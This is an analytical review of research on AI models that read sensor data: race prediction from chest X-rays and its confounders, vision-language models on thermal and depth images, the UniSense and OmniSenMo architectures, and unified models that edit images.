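X-rays are invisible, but radiologists have worked with X-ray images for more than a century. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from about 680,000 chest X-rays in three American collections. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. They report that radiologists widely believe nobody can tell a patient's race from such images, though none of the experiments they list tested radiologists.

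The models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. Models for other body parts did well too, with 0.81 for mammograms and up to 0.96 for CT scans of the chest. Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation:

| What the model had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| The patient's diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
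| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 at most |
| X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, mainly bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

The model still worked on images too degraded for any radiologist to read. When a filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, the model performed well even after the researchers could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. In most cases, it did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. It did better than guessing even with a picture of 4 × 4 pixels.

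When the researchers trained a model on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, its AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with their other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images, which could explain some of the drop, but the article's discussion doesn't mention this result.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the models did not depend on proxies for race or on how the images were made, but later work has weakened that conclusion. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect the models' predictions. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the position from which the X-ray is taken as a major contributor. They also cite a study that identified race using only a count of the pixels in each shade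 of grey, which depends on the exposure and the machine's software as well as the patient's body. How the images were made can't fully explain the results, though, because Gichoya and colleagues still got good predictions when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital.

### How a scanner can give the answer away

A *confounder* varies along with the answer and leaves a trace in the image, so a model can use it instead of the thing researchers care about. Suppose a hospital X-rays 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without. Staff use a portable machine for anyone too ill to stand, which is 400 of the patients with pneumonia and 100 of the others. A model that labels every picture from the portable machine as pneumonia, and every other picture as not, is right 80% of the time without learning anything about lungs. In a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone, it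 does no better than chance.

Real models have taken such shortcuts. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a model for detecting Covid-19 that relied heavily on the letter R, which radiographers put on an X-ray to mark the patient's right side. Newer machines may add the letter more often, or hospitals in hard-hit regions may have used it routinely. Covid patients also often lay face down, which makes it practical to put the marker on the detector.

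Researchers can check for a confounder in several ways. They can try to predict the answer from the suspected confounder alone, as Gichoya and colleagues did with body mass index. They can also hold it constant. In the pneumonia example, testing the model only on portable X-rays would reveal the problem, because the model would classify every patient as ill. A third way is to match the groups in advance. When Delavari's group later studied sex differences in diabetic eye disease, it matched men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*.

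Scanner settings are often on file, so they are easier to check than most other things that could mislead a model. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that looks for a weak heartbeat in ordinary chest CT scans, which doctors usually order for other reasons. At two hospitals, the researchers compared the scanner's voltage, current and slice thickness between patients with and without the condition. If the settings had differed a lot, the model might have been detecting them instead of the condition.

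Researchers can also remove part of the picture. Sutariya and Petersen trained models to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze them, and measured how well a small added classifier could predict race from their embeddings. On X-rays from a different collection, cropping the picture to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed the accuracy of diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC to 0.57 but made diagnosis clearly worse. Neither method made much difference on the collection the models were trained on.

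Even before cropping, these AUCs were far below the 0.97 or more of models trained to predict race. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that a model can learn something from an image without using it for another task. Researchers still disagree about whether diagnostic models use race. MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Sutariya and Petersen cite other studies in which such gaps tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and how common each disease was.

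### Checking a prediction that nobody can see

When a model marks a broken rib, a radiologist can look at the spot and disagree. Nobody can check a model this way when it predicts sex from a retinal photograph or race from a chest X-ray. People can't tell from the image whether the prediction is wrong, or whether the model got it right by picking up traces of the scanner instead of something about the patient.

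Heat maps are of limited help in showing what the models detect. Poplin and colleagues asked three ophthalmologists to judge 100 heat maps for each prediction. For blood pressure, the maps highlighted blood vessels 98% of the time, which makes medical sense. For body mass index, 99% highlighted no specific feature. But the maps came from separate, smaller models, so they are only indirect evidence about the models that produced the published scores. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that their maps highlighted, the AUC for predicting race fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

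A convincing explanation can also be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes drugs that doctors gave after heart attacks to prevent irregular heartbeats. The reasoning seemed sound, but the drugs increased deaths.

Outcomes are a better check. If a model gives each of 1,000 people a 10% risk of a heart attack within five years, about 100 of them should have one. Researchers can count the heart attacks without seeing the sign in the photograph, but the count takes five years and can't show whether the model was right about any one person. They have to judge predictions of disease from sleep recordings the same way. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* uses outcomes to check a model that predicts age from the retina. It finds that the gap between a person's predicted and actual age is associated with dementia,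 heart disease and death. If the model's errors about age were only noise, they shouldn't be related to who falls ill.

A model that does well on one hospital's outcomes could still depend on that hospital's scanners, so it also has to be tested at a hospital that works differently. If both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, the pneumonia model passes in both while still depending on the type of scanner.

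Race is an odd case because these checks can confirm the prediction without showing what the model detected. The prediction will match the patient's record whether the model detected something about the body or about how hospitals X-ray different groups of patients. Only the tests for confounders can distinguish between these explanations, and researchers can only test for the confounders they think of.

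### How much needs no new sensor?

Finding people through a wall and picking out the full box both required a radar, but the predictions from eye photographs, X-rays, CT scans and sleep recordings needed no new sensor. In medicine, a large share, and probably most, of the results that people call "beyond human" come from reading existing recordings in finer detail.

Archives are a large part of the reason. Models trained on a few thousand eye photographs predict sex with an AUC of only about 0.7, and it took 1.8 million photographs to reach 0.97. Hospitals have collections of that size, with years of diagnoses attached, for the instruments they already use, while the inventor of a new sensor starts with no data. This counts against Donoghue's belief that archived data from fixed sensors will bring only limited progress.

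Her belief looks better supported where the image limits what a model can find. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a team that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from fundus photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which use infrared light to record the layers of the retina. Predicting heart disease matters much more to patients than predicting sex, but for that task Poplin and colleagues' finer reading of the photograph added nothing measurable to a standard risk calculator.

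## Can one general-purpose model read many kinds of sensor?

Few sensors have archives as large as those of eye photographs. A multimodal language model might partly make up for that, because it has trained on a great deal of text about heat, distance and X-rays. If it can apply what it learned from that text to a sensor's readings, it may need little or no training data for a new sensor.

### Showing the model a picture

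The easiest test is to turn a sensor's readings into a picture and give it to the model like any photograph. *SPARK* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) did this with ten models and four kinds of picture: ordinary photographs, thermal images, X-rays and depth maps, in which each pixel's shade shows how far away the surface is. Many of its 6,248 questions are only about what is in the picture, such as whether there is a car or how many people there are. Others require *sensory reasoning*, which means connecting the picture to what the sensor physically measures.

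The models were much better at naming things than at sensory reasoning. InternVL2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 97.2% of questions about whether something was present in a photograph and 90.5% of those about thermal images. On sensory reasoning, it scored 99.1% with photographs but only 61.5% with thermal images.

Yu and colleagues then added one sentence to each question, such as "This is a thermal image." Scores for sensory reasoning rose, in some cases by a lot:

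| Model | Thermal | Thermal, sensor named | Depth | Depth, sensor named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% | 81.0% | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| InternVL2 | 61.5% | 85.5% | 79.9% | 99.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.0% | 96.5% | 75.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 94.0% | 85.8% | 99.6% |

For X-rays, the sentence made at most a 3.3-point difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned the relevant physics from text but weren't fully using it. This is plausible, since the models could often identify the sensor when asked. Another possible explanation is that once the question names the sensor, a model can pick the right answer about thermal cameras without using the picture. Asking the same questions with the sentence but no picture would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

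### Mistaking heat for sunlight

The same group later built a harder test, VS-TDX, described in *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It has 10,160 questions about thermal images, depth maps and X-rays. GPT-4o drafted the questions and people corrected them. The group chose wrong answer options that match common mistakes. In one example, InternVL2 correctly identifies a thermal image but attributes its bright areas to reflected sunlight, when they are warm surfaces.

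The table compares how often four models could tell whether an object was present ("object") with how often they understood what the sensor measured ("sensor"):

| Model | Thermal: object | Thermal: sensor | Depth: object | Depth: sensor | X-ray: object | X-ray: sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 69.7% | 84.9% | 33.6% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 81.8% | 68.7% | 82.1% | 32.5% | 76.7% | 76.2% |
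| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 64.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 72.9% |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 83.5% | 66.0% | 75.9% | 43.1% | 77.9% | 81.6% |

Depth maps caused by far the most trouble. They look like grey photographs, so a model that treats them as photographs can still find a chair but will misread changes in brightness, which represent changes in distance. X-rays caused the least trouble, perhaps because the web has so many of them with explanations attached.

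GPT-4o scored 85.8% on understanding depth maps in SPARK and 33.6% in VS-TDX. The pictures and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that such scores depend heavily on how tempting the wrong answers are. Neither number is a good estimate of how well GPT-4o understands depth sensors in general.

These models are all at least a year old, so current ones may do better. In ThermEval, Gemini 3 Pro read temperatures off a colour bar more accurately than people did. But Shrivastava and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in models from 0.3 billion to over 200 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone doesn't fix the problem. Models that couldn't read the colour bar also did badly at estimating temperatures.

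Extra training on sensor images seems to help, though it is unclear how much. Chung and colleagues report consistent gains from training on a small amount of sensor data with many plausible wrong answers for the model to reject. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thermal questions. They call the gains marginal in their abstract, but say in their introduction that the model got close to human performance on several tasks.

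### How UniSense attaches a sensor

Not every sensor produces something that looks like a picture. A gas sensor, for example, produces a few wavy lines. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Omni*, present UniSense, which connects eight kinds of input to Qwen3.5, an open language model that already accepts images. The eight are:

- depth maps
- thermal images
- touch, recorded as pictures of a soft gel pressed against an object
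- point clouds, which are sets of measured points in three-dimensional space
- radar
- the motion sensors found in phones
- the movements of a human skeleton
- smell

The smell sensor has six gas detectors, and each input contains 100 readings from each of them. UniSense processes them in four steps:

1. A *tokenizer* slides a short window along the readings and produces 100 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers of the same length that the model's vision encoder normally gets for a small patch of a photograph.
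2. The vision encoder processes the tokens and merges them into 25.
3. A small network called a *projector* adjusts these 25 tokens. At the start of training, it leaves them unchanged, and it gradually learns a correction.
4. The language model takes in the adjusted tokens together with a written question, and answers in words.

In symbols, the sensor's reading x becomes

Z = P(E(T(x)))

where T is the tokenizer, E the encoder, P the projector and Z the tokens that enter the language model. Each sensor has its own projector, but they all share one encoder. Thermal images, depth maps and touch images use the tokenizer that Qwen3.5 already has for photographs. Radar needs its own, which turns up to 32 moments of scattered points, each with a position, a speed and a signal strength, into tokens that the encoder merges into 16.

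The encoder and the language model both stay fixed during sensor training. The smell tokenizer therefore has to learn to express gas readings in a form that an encoder trained on photographs can use, and it isn't obvious that this should work.

### Captions first, then experts

In the first of two training stages, UniSense learns to connect each sensor with language, using captions that describe the physical content of each recording. One thermal caption explains that whiter regions are hotter and that a scooter rider's face and neck are warmer than his clothes. Models got this connection between brightness and heat wrong in VS-TDX.

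In this stage, the model trains mainly to answer questions about the recordings. Xiong and colleagues add two smaller objectives, with weights of 0.08 and 0.04 relative to the main one. In the larger, a separate small network has to reproduce the caption from the sensor's tokens, which it can't do for a caption about temperature if the tokens contain nothing about temperature. The other is a contrastive loss, like ImageBind's but with captions in place of photographs. Before comparing a recording with the captions, the software runs both through the first eight layers of the language model, so the match depends on how that model represents them.

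The second stage adds small trainable networks, called *experts*, inside the language model. Each sensor has its own set of three in each layer that uses them. If h is the list of numbers for one sensor token partway through the model, the new calculation is

h′ = F(h) + (α/r) Σᵢ wᵢ(h) Rᵢ(h)

F is the layer's original calculation, which stays fixed. R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the three experts, and their weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. A small network called a router sets the weights separately for each token, so one smell token might get weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next might get 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The factor α/r, which is 2 here, scales the correction.

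The experts are small because they adjust each large grid of weights through two thin grids. For a grid of 4,000 by 12,000, the two thin grids contain about 0.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with 48 million in the full grid. In the 9-billion-parameter version of UniSense, only eight layers have experts.

Text, photographs and speech skip the experts, so a prompt without sensor data goes through the same weights as before sensor training, and the model's answers to it can't have become worse. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 83.6%, compared with 80.5% for the best other model in the comparison. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, it scored 87.5%, and the best other model scored 88.2%.

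UniSense's design guarantees that sensor training preserved the model's abilities, so these scores, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign of this, add no evidence for it. The design also means that sensor training can't have improved UniSense's answers about ordinary text or photographs. The scores could have changed in an earlier step, when the team adjusted the language model on about 3.1 million conversations to add speech. The comparison has no scores for the original Qwen3.5, so it doesn't show whether that step helped or hurt.

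### Results on eight kinds of sensor

Xiong and colleagues tested UniSense on 12 sensor benchmarks. The table shows the scores of its 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions next to the best score of any other model in their comparison. The measures differ from row to row, but higher is always better.

| Input | Task | Best other model | UniSense 2B | UniSense 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and depth map | Spatial questions (SpatialBench, four tasks) | 68.1 | 67.2 | 70.1 |
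| Photo and depth map | Objects' positions in homes (RoboSpatial-Home) | 78.1 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Point cloud and photos | Questions about rooms (ScanQA) | 90.9 | 90.0 | 99.6 |
| Touch | Comparing properties (Octopi) | 57.3 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Touch | Matching properties to objects (Octopi) | 64.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| Motion sensors | Activities (HHAR) | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Motion sensors | Activities (MotionSense) | 83 | 75 | 87 |
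| Motion sensors | Activities (Shoaib) | 81 | 72 | 81 |
| Motion sensors | Activities (UCI) | 79 | 87 | 90 |
| Thermal | Infrared-Benchmark, after fine-tuning | 79.0 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Radar | Recognising actions (MM-Fi) | 61.4 | 61.0 | 65.2 |
| Skeleton | Multiple-choice questions (QuAnTS) | 88.0 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Smell | Naming the substance (SmellNet) | 57.9 | 65.2 | 74.5 |

The larger version leads in 11 of the 13 rows and ties in one, while the smaller version leads in only six. Many of the specialised competitors have 3 to 8 billion parameters and use older language models, so some of the larger version's lead probably comes from Qwen3.5 being bigger and newer.

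The smell result is the most surprising. UniSense picked the right substance from a list of 50 in its prompt 74.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best specialised network and 2% for guessing. The team trained it on recordings from five days and tested it on 502 short windows from a sixth, which matters because gas detectors tend to drift from day to day. A lead of 16.6 points on 502 windows is unlikely to be luck, though windows from the same recording aren't fully independent. All the test substances were in the training data, and the test doesn't show whether UniSense would work with another sensor unit.

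It is unclear why a language model is so good at this, since naming a substance from a list takes little reasoning. The larger version beat the smaller one by 9.3 points, so the language model matters in some way. Training the same design from random weights would show whether the benefit comes from pretraining on text and images or only from the model's size.

### How strict are the tests?

The team split each motion-sensor dataset at random into short windows, so the test can include a few seconds of someone's walk while the training data contains other seconds of the same walk. The score of 97 on HHAR is therefore a poor guide to how well UniSense would do with a stranger's phone.

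The radar test was much stricter, with a room and people that weren't in the training data. UniSense had to choose among 27 actions, such as a squat or a wave of the left hand, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. UniSense was right 65.2% of the time. That is impressive for scattered radar points, but only 3.8 percentage points better than HoloLLM, an earlier model that connects sensors to language.

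Xiong and colleagues also report that UniSense has a far larger lead over HoloLLM in describing the radar recordings in words, 46.1 to 24.5. These are METEOR scores, which compare the wording of a description with that of a reference description. The smaller version of UniSense scored 46.0 even though it recognised slightly fewer actions than HoloLLM, so most of the lead probably comes from wording closer to the reference rather than from extracting more information from the radar.

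The skeleton result has a similar problem. One competing system received the correct list of actions and scored only 88.0 on multiple-choice questions. A system that already has the right actions doesn't need better perception, so UniSense's score of 99.6 must largely reflect more practice with this dataset's computer-generated questions.

UniSense scored 74.3 on rooms with the point cloud alone and 99.6 with photographs added. Xiong and colleagues present these scores as evidence that the model can combine a new sensor with ordinary images. But the difference measures what photographs add to a point cloud. Measuring what the point cloud adds would require testing UniSense on photographs alone. Another model that used only photographs scored 90.9, so the point cloud may add much less than 25 points.

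Part of the improvement on thermal images may come from the newer language model. On IF-Bench, a separate set of questions about infrared pictures, the larger UniSense scored 81.0%, while Qwen3-VL, a general model with 8 billion parameters and no thermal experts, scored 78.8%. A comparison with Qwen3.5 before sensor training would be the most informative, but the published tables don't include it.

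Xiong and colleagues compared different ways of training UniSense. They started with a version that learned only from questions and answers and had one small add-on network for all the sensors. Adding the two caption objectives improved its scores on depth, point clouds, motion sensors, thermal images and radar, and giving each sensor its own experts improved them again. The comparison did not include smell.

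Separate experts for each sensor also beat a shared set on every sensor tested. However, each sensor had three experts of its own, while the shared set had three for all the sensors, so extra capacity may explain some of the difference. Adding experts to more layers did not always help, as UniSense recognised 65.2% of the radar actions with experts in only eight layers and 63.8% with experts in every layer.

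### What is in a million samples?

UniSense trained on about one million sensor samples. Each sample is a question or instruction paired with an answer, and the team wrote many of them for each recording. The extra questions may help, but they add no measurements. The smell data consists of roughly 2,500 windows, which became 50,400 samples. For radar, 12,600 recordings became about 121,000 samples.

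Software also estimated some of the depth maps from photographs that had none, rather than a sensor measuring them. By the data-processing inequality, such a map adds no information about the scene, though it may still help the model use the photograph.

Language models wrote or rewrote many of the captions. For radar, GPT-5.1 improved existing captions using the name of the action, such as "left twist". The caption for that action says that someone rotates their torso to the left, which a person watching could have written. It doesn't mention other details of the echoes, such as how the person breathes.

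Qwen3.5's training on text can supply UniSense with general facts, such as that a kettle is hot or what a squat involves. But UniSense has to learn from sensor data what a squat looks like in radar points or how a substance affects six gas detectors. In nearly all of the tests, people already knew the answer because they had watched the movement, touched the object or chosen the substance. UniSense shows that one language model can answer questions about many signals that people can't read directly, but the tests don't show it finding anything in those signals that nobody had labelled.

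### Using the skeleton as a common language

For human movement, points on the body can be used instead of captions to link different sensors. *OmniSenMo* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) connects five sensors to a language model: an ordinary camera, a depth camera, a laser scanner, radar and Wi-Fi. Each sensor has an encoder that describes the same 17 points on the body, mostly joints. For every moment, the encoder produces one token per point, and it is trained so that the token gives the point's position and type of movement. A token for the left wrist therefore means much the same whether it came from the camera or from Wi-Fi.

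This makes it easy to combine sensors, because the model can compare each one's data on the left wrist and give more weight to the sensor that is usually best for wrists. It also lets the model work when some sensors are missing. During training, the researchers hide some sensors at random, and the model has to predict the hidden sensors' joint tokens from the rest.

OmniSenMo uses a simulator to get around the shortage of paired recordings. The simulator takes motion-capture recordings of real people and calculates what each of the five sensors would have recorded, for example by adding up the radio waves that bounce off every small patch of the body's surface. It uses physics to work out the echoes from each pose, unlike the echo generator in MIMORPHEUS. OmniSenMo trains first on the simulated recordings, then on real ones. Its language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, stays fixed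 apart from small trainable additions.

OmniSenMo and UniSense both use the MM-Fi dataset, but their scores aren't comparable. UniSense used only radar and had to recognise familiar actions in a new room. OmniSenMo used all five sensors and had to recognise actions that were missing from its real training data. It was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for HoloLLM. Its average error in joint position was 84.1 mm, only slightly better than the 89.0 mm of LEO-Fuse, a model built to combine sensors. Even without the ordinary camera, OmniSenMo did better on these tasks than both competitors with it.

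OmniSenMo has a large lead on new actions, but it may have trained on simulated versions of some of them, because the motion-capture collection is diverse and comes with written descriptions. The result is still useful in practice because it suggests that developers can teach a model some movements without recording anyone performing them in front of a radar.

The method depends on all five sensors observing a human body, because it uses the body's joints as the common reference. Gas readings and thermal images of machines have no joints, so a model for those inputs needs another way to connect them, such as UniSense's captions.

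## Does training on text and images together make a model better at editing images?

UniSense and OmniSenMo add sensors to language models that had already learned from text and photographs. Training on each of those two modalities may also make a model better at the other. Image editing is a good test of this, because a model has to understand a written request and a picture before it can produce a new picture. Results on editing are evidence about transfer, which is improvement on one task or modality caused by training on another. They can't show what models gain from senses that people lack, because text and photographs are both human modalities.

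Training on text and images together seems to improve image editing, but the gains in the best-controlled comparisons are small, and some ways of combining the two make a model worse.

### How one model edits a photograph

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a closed cabinet and asks to see it with the drawers open. A *unified multimodal model*, one that both interprets images and produces them, can handle the whole request. BAGEL is an open model of this kind that ByteDance released in May 2025, and Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, explain how it works. An edit takes four steps:

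1. Two encoders process the photograph. One captures what is in it, such as a cabinet with three drawers. The other keeps the fine detail needed to redraw it, such as the grain of the wood.
2. The new picture starts as a set of tokens filled with random noise.
3. The model removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the new tokens can draw on the instruction and on both encodings of the photograph.
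4. A decoder turns the finished tokens into pixels.

Each token covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens.

The model learns to remove noise by a method called *rectified flow*. During training, software mixes each number x in a real picture's tokens with a random number ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

where t sets the amount of noise. The model gets the mixture and has to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. If x is 0.8, ε is −0.4 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the right answer is 1.2. Going half that distance from 0.2 leads back to 0.8.

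BAGEL has two equally sized branches of about 7 billion parameters each. One handles text and interprets images, and the other produces images. They exchange information at every layer. To learn editing, BAGEL trained on existing collections of edits and on 45 million sequences of video frames. Two frames from the same clip show a scene before and after a change, and a small captioning model describes the change, which gives a source picture, an instruction and a result.

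The alternative is to use two models in sequence. A planner takes the photograph and writes an explicit instruction, such as "pull out all three drawers and keep the lighting the same", and an executor makes the edit. A developer can replace either model without retraining the other. But the planner can pass on only what it writes down, and a sentence about a photograph leaves out most of what the photograph shows.

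### When does the ability to edit appear?

Deng and colleagues tested saved copies of BAGEL from different points in its training, which ran to about 5.1 trillion tokens in its two main stages. For each ability, they noted when the model reached 85% of its best score:

| Ability | Test | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | Average of six benchmarks | 0.18 trillion |
| Producing images from text | GenEval | 0.68 trillion |
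| Simple editing | GEdit-Bench | 2.64 trillion |
| Reasoning-heavy editing | IntelligentBench | 3.61 trillion |

GEdit-Bench consists of requests that users posted on the web. The team wrote the 350 requests in IntelligentBench itself, and the model has to work out what each one means before it can edit the image. A typical request is to surround a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi.

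The team calls an ability "emerging" if it is absent early in training and present later. Its main example is reasoning-heavy editing, where the score rose from 15 to 45 after about 3 trillion tokens.

The 85% mark is weak evidence that any ability appeared suddenly. A score that rose in a straight line from zero over 5.1 trillion tokens would reach 85% of its final value at about 4.3 trillion, and reasoning-heavy editing reached that mark earlier. It is also unsurprising that understanding reached it early, because BAGEL started from a language model and an image encoder that other developers had already trained.

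Even the jump from 15 to 45 could come from gradual progress. Suppose an edit works only if the model gets four things right, such as the country, the flower, the statue and the lighting. If the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 60% to 80%, the chance of getting all four right rises from 13% to 41%.

The training also changed shortly before the jump. Between the two main stages, the team doubled the maximum size of the pictures the model produced, from 512 to 1,024 pixels. It also doubled the share of training examples that mix text with several images, from 15% to 30%. These examples are the most like editing, so they may have caused much of the improvement, but the team did not train a second model on the old mixture for comparison.

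Deng and colleagues think it unlikely that the metric misled them, and they also looked at the pictures. Before it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the model often returned the source picture almost unchanged when a request needed reasoning. After that, it made sensible edits. The model's behaviour did change, but a handful of pictures can't show how abruptly. The evidence for the order in which the abilities developed is much stronger than the evidence for a sudden leap.

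On GEdit-Bench, which tests simpler edits, BAGEL scored 6.52 out of 10, slightly below the 6.70 of Step1X-Edit, a specialised editing model. On IntelligentBench, which tests edits that require reasoning, it scored 44.9 to Step1X-Edit's 14.9. Removing the encoder that captures what is in the photograph hardly affected BAGEL's simple edits but lowered its score on reasoning-heavy ones by 16%. Both results fit the idea that understanding helps when a request requires reasoning. But the two models differ in far more than whether they are unified, and BAGEL's own developers designed IntelligentBench.

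BAGEL can also write out its reasoning before it draws, which raised its IntelligentBench score from 44.9 to 55.3. One possible reason is that knowledge a model can express in words doesn't automatically affect its pictures. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) tested this by changing individual facts inside unified models. The altered models gave the new fact in text about 92% of the time, but their pictures matched it in at most 18.5% of checks. Prompting the models to bring up the new fact before drawing raised the pictures' accuracy by up to 18.6 percentage points.

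### Three ways to combine seeing and drawing

BAGEL trained on everything at once, so its scores can't show how much learning to understand images helped it edit them. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, trained matched models to separate the effects. All started from the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and none used a pretrained image encoder, so any skill with images had to come from the experiment's own training.

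For each of two designs, the team trained one model only to answer questions about images, one only to produce images, and one to do both. The joint model received as many examples of each kind as the corresponding single-purpose model: about 78 million of understanding images, 159 million of producing images from text and 26.5 million of editing images.

The designs differ in which tokens share a set of weights:

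- In the *shared* design, everything goes through the same network.
- In the design *split by modality*, text goes through the language model and all image tokens go through a new branch that starts from random weights.
- In the design *split by task*, text and the images to be interpreted go through the language model, and only the image being produced goes through a new branch.

In the split designs, tokens in one branch can still use information from tokens in the other. The first three columns of scores below measure understanding, and the last three measure image generation from text. The scores in rows marked "separate" come from two single-purpose models.

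| Design and training | General questions | Text and charts | Spatial questions | GenEval2 | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, separate | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 79.1 | 7.05 |
| Shared, joint | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 78.1 | 5.92 |
| Split by modality, separate | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 7.72 |
| Split by modality, joint | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 83.1 | 7.97 |
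| Split by task, joint | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 82.3 | 7.90 |

(GenEval2 and DPG-Bench check whether a picture matches its description. HPSv3 predicts how much people would like it.)

Joint training had opposite effects in the first two designs. In the shared network, understanding improved slightly and the pictures got worse, mostly in how appealing they were, since the GenEval2 score barely changed. When all image tokens had their own branch, the pictures improved and understanding fell on all three measures, by almost five points on text and charts.

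Wu and colleagues suggest that whichever objective influences the shared weights more will dominate. A network that started as a language model is already suited to understanding. A new branch lacks that advantage, and in this experiment it also received more than twice as many examples of producing images as of interpreting them, which may have led production to dominate.

Each kind of training still had a useful effect on the other. The team froze the shared models and trained small add-ons that used the models' internal features to name objects, outline them and estimate distances. The joint model's features worked better, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In the design split by modality, joint training brought the features of images being produced closer to those of their captions.

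The design split by task avoids both losses and has the best or nearly the best score in every column. But the table has no single-purpose models of this design, so it can't show how much of the result comes from joint training. Some of the design's lead may also come from an extra training task, rebuilding pictures with half of their tokens hidden, which made up 20% of its examples.

None of the table's columns measures editing either, so the evidence on editing comes from the team's other experiments. The table shows that combining the two kinds of training can help or hurt, depending on the design.

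### Changing the camera's position

One of those experiments tested spatial edits. The model gets a photograph of a room and an instruction to move the camera, and it has to produce the view from the new position. In a related task, it gets four frames of a five-frame sequence and has to produce the missing middle one.

Wu and colleagues trained one model only on tasks like these and another on the same tasks plus questions about distance, viewpoint and camera movement. The second model placed the camera more accurately, with a viewpoint error of 0.377 instead of 0.406, about 7% less. Its version of the missing frame was also closer to the real one, scoring 19.2 decibels instead of 16.8, or roughly 40% less squared error per pixel. The added training consisted of questions and answers, so this is good evidence that learning to interpret images can improve an edit.

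Adding the image tasks to training also improved the model's spatial understanding, raising its average score across nine benchmarks from 57.2 to 59.0.

The team got a similar result with icons written as computer code. One model learned to draw an icon from its code, another to write the code for a picture of an icon, and a third to do both. Joint training raised the drawing score from 80.2 to 86.5 and the code-writing score from 80.6 to 81.7. In both experiments, the two tasks require much the same knowledge, and Wu and colleagues think transfer depends on this overlap.

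A third experiment, on geometry, included a control for extra practice. Training a model to draw and edit diagrams, as well as to solve problems, raised its score on the Geometry3K test from 59.9 to 65.4. The team then turned the same diagrams into writing exercises, in which the model described a figure or the change between two figures. Training on these instead raised the score to 63.6, so about two thirds of the gain on that test could have come from more practice with geometry, without drawing. On MathVerse, a broader test, the writing exercises lowered the score by one point, while drawing raised it by three.

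### One model or a planner and an executor?

Wu and colleagues also compared the two ways of handling a request that needs reasoning. They trained three models on the same set of examples. Each example contains a source picture, a vague request, an explicit instruction and a finished edit. The end-to-end model learned to write the explicit instruction and then make the edit. The planner learned only to write the instruction. The executor learned to make the edit from the picture, the vague request and the explicit instruction.

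All three started from the same trained model, the one split by task. The results on two benchmarks of reasoning-heavy editing were:

| Test | Planner and executor | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| RISEBench, changes over time | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| RISEBench, cause and effect | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| RISEBench, spatial | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| RISEBench, logic puzzles | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| *RISEBench, overall* | *16.7* | *18.9* |
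| *KRIS-Bench, overall* | *66.5* | *68.3* |

The end-to-end model leads slightly on both benchmarks. On RISEBench, it succeeded on 68 of 360 requests and the pipeline on 60, a difference that could easily be luck. The pipeline led on logic puzzles, but by only two requests. KRIS-Bench makes the result somewhat more convincing, because the end-to-end model led in all three categories, by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

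The comparison is fair to both sides, but developers rarely need to keep it fair. Someone building a pipeline would probably use the best available language model as the planner, which could be hundreds of times larger than the one tested here. A better planner might well raise the score by more than two points.

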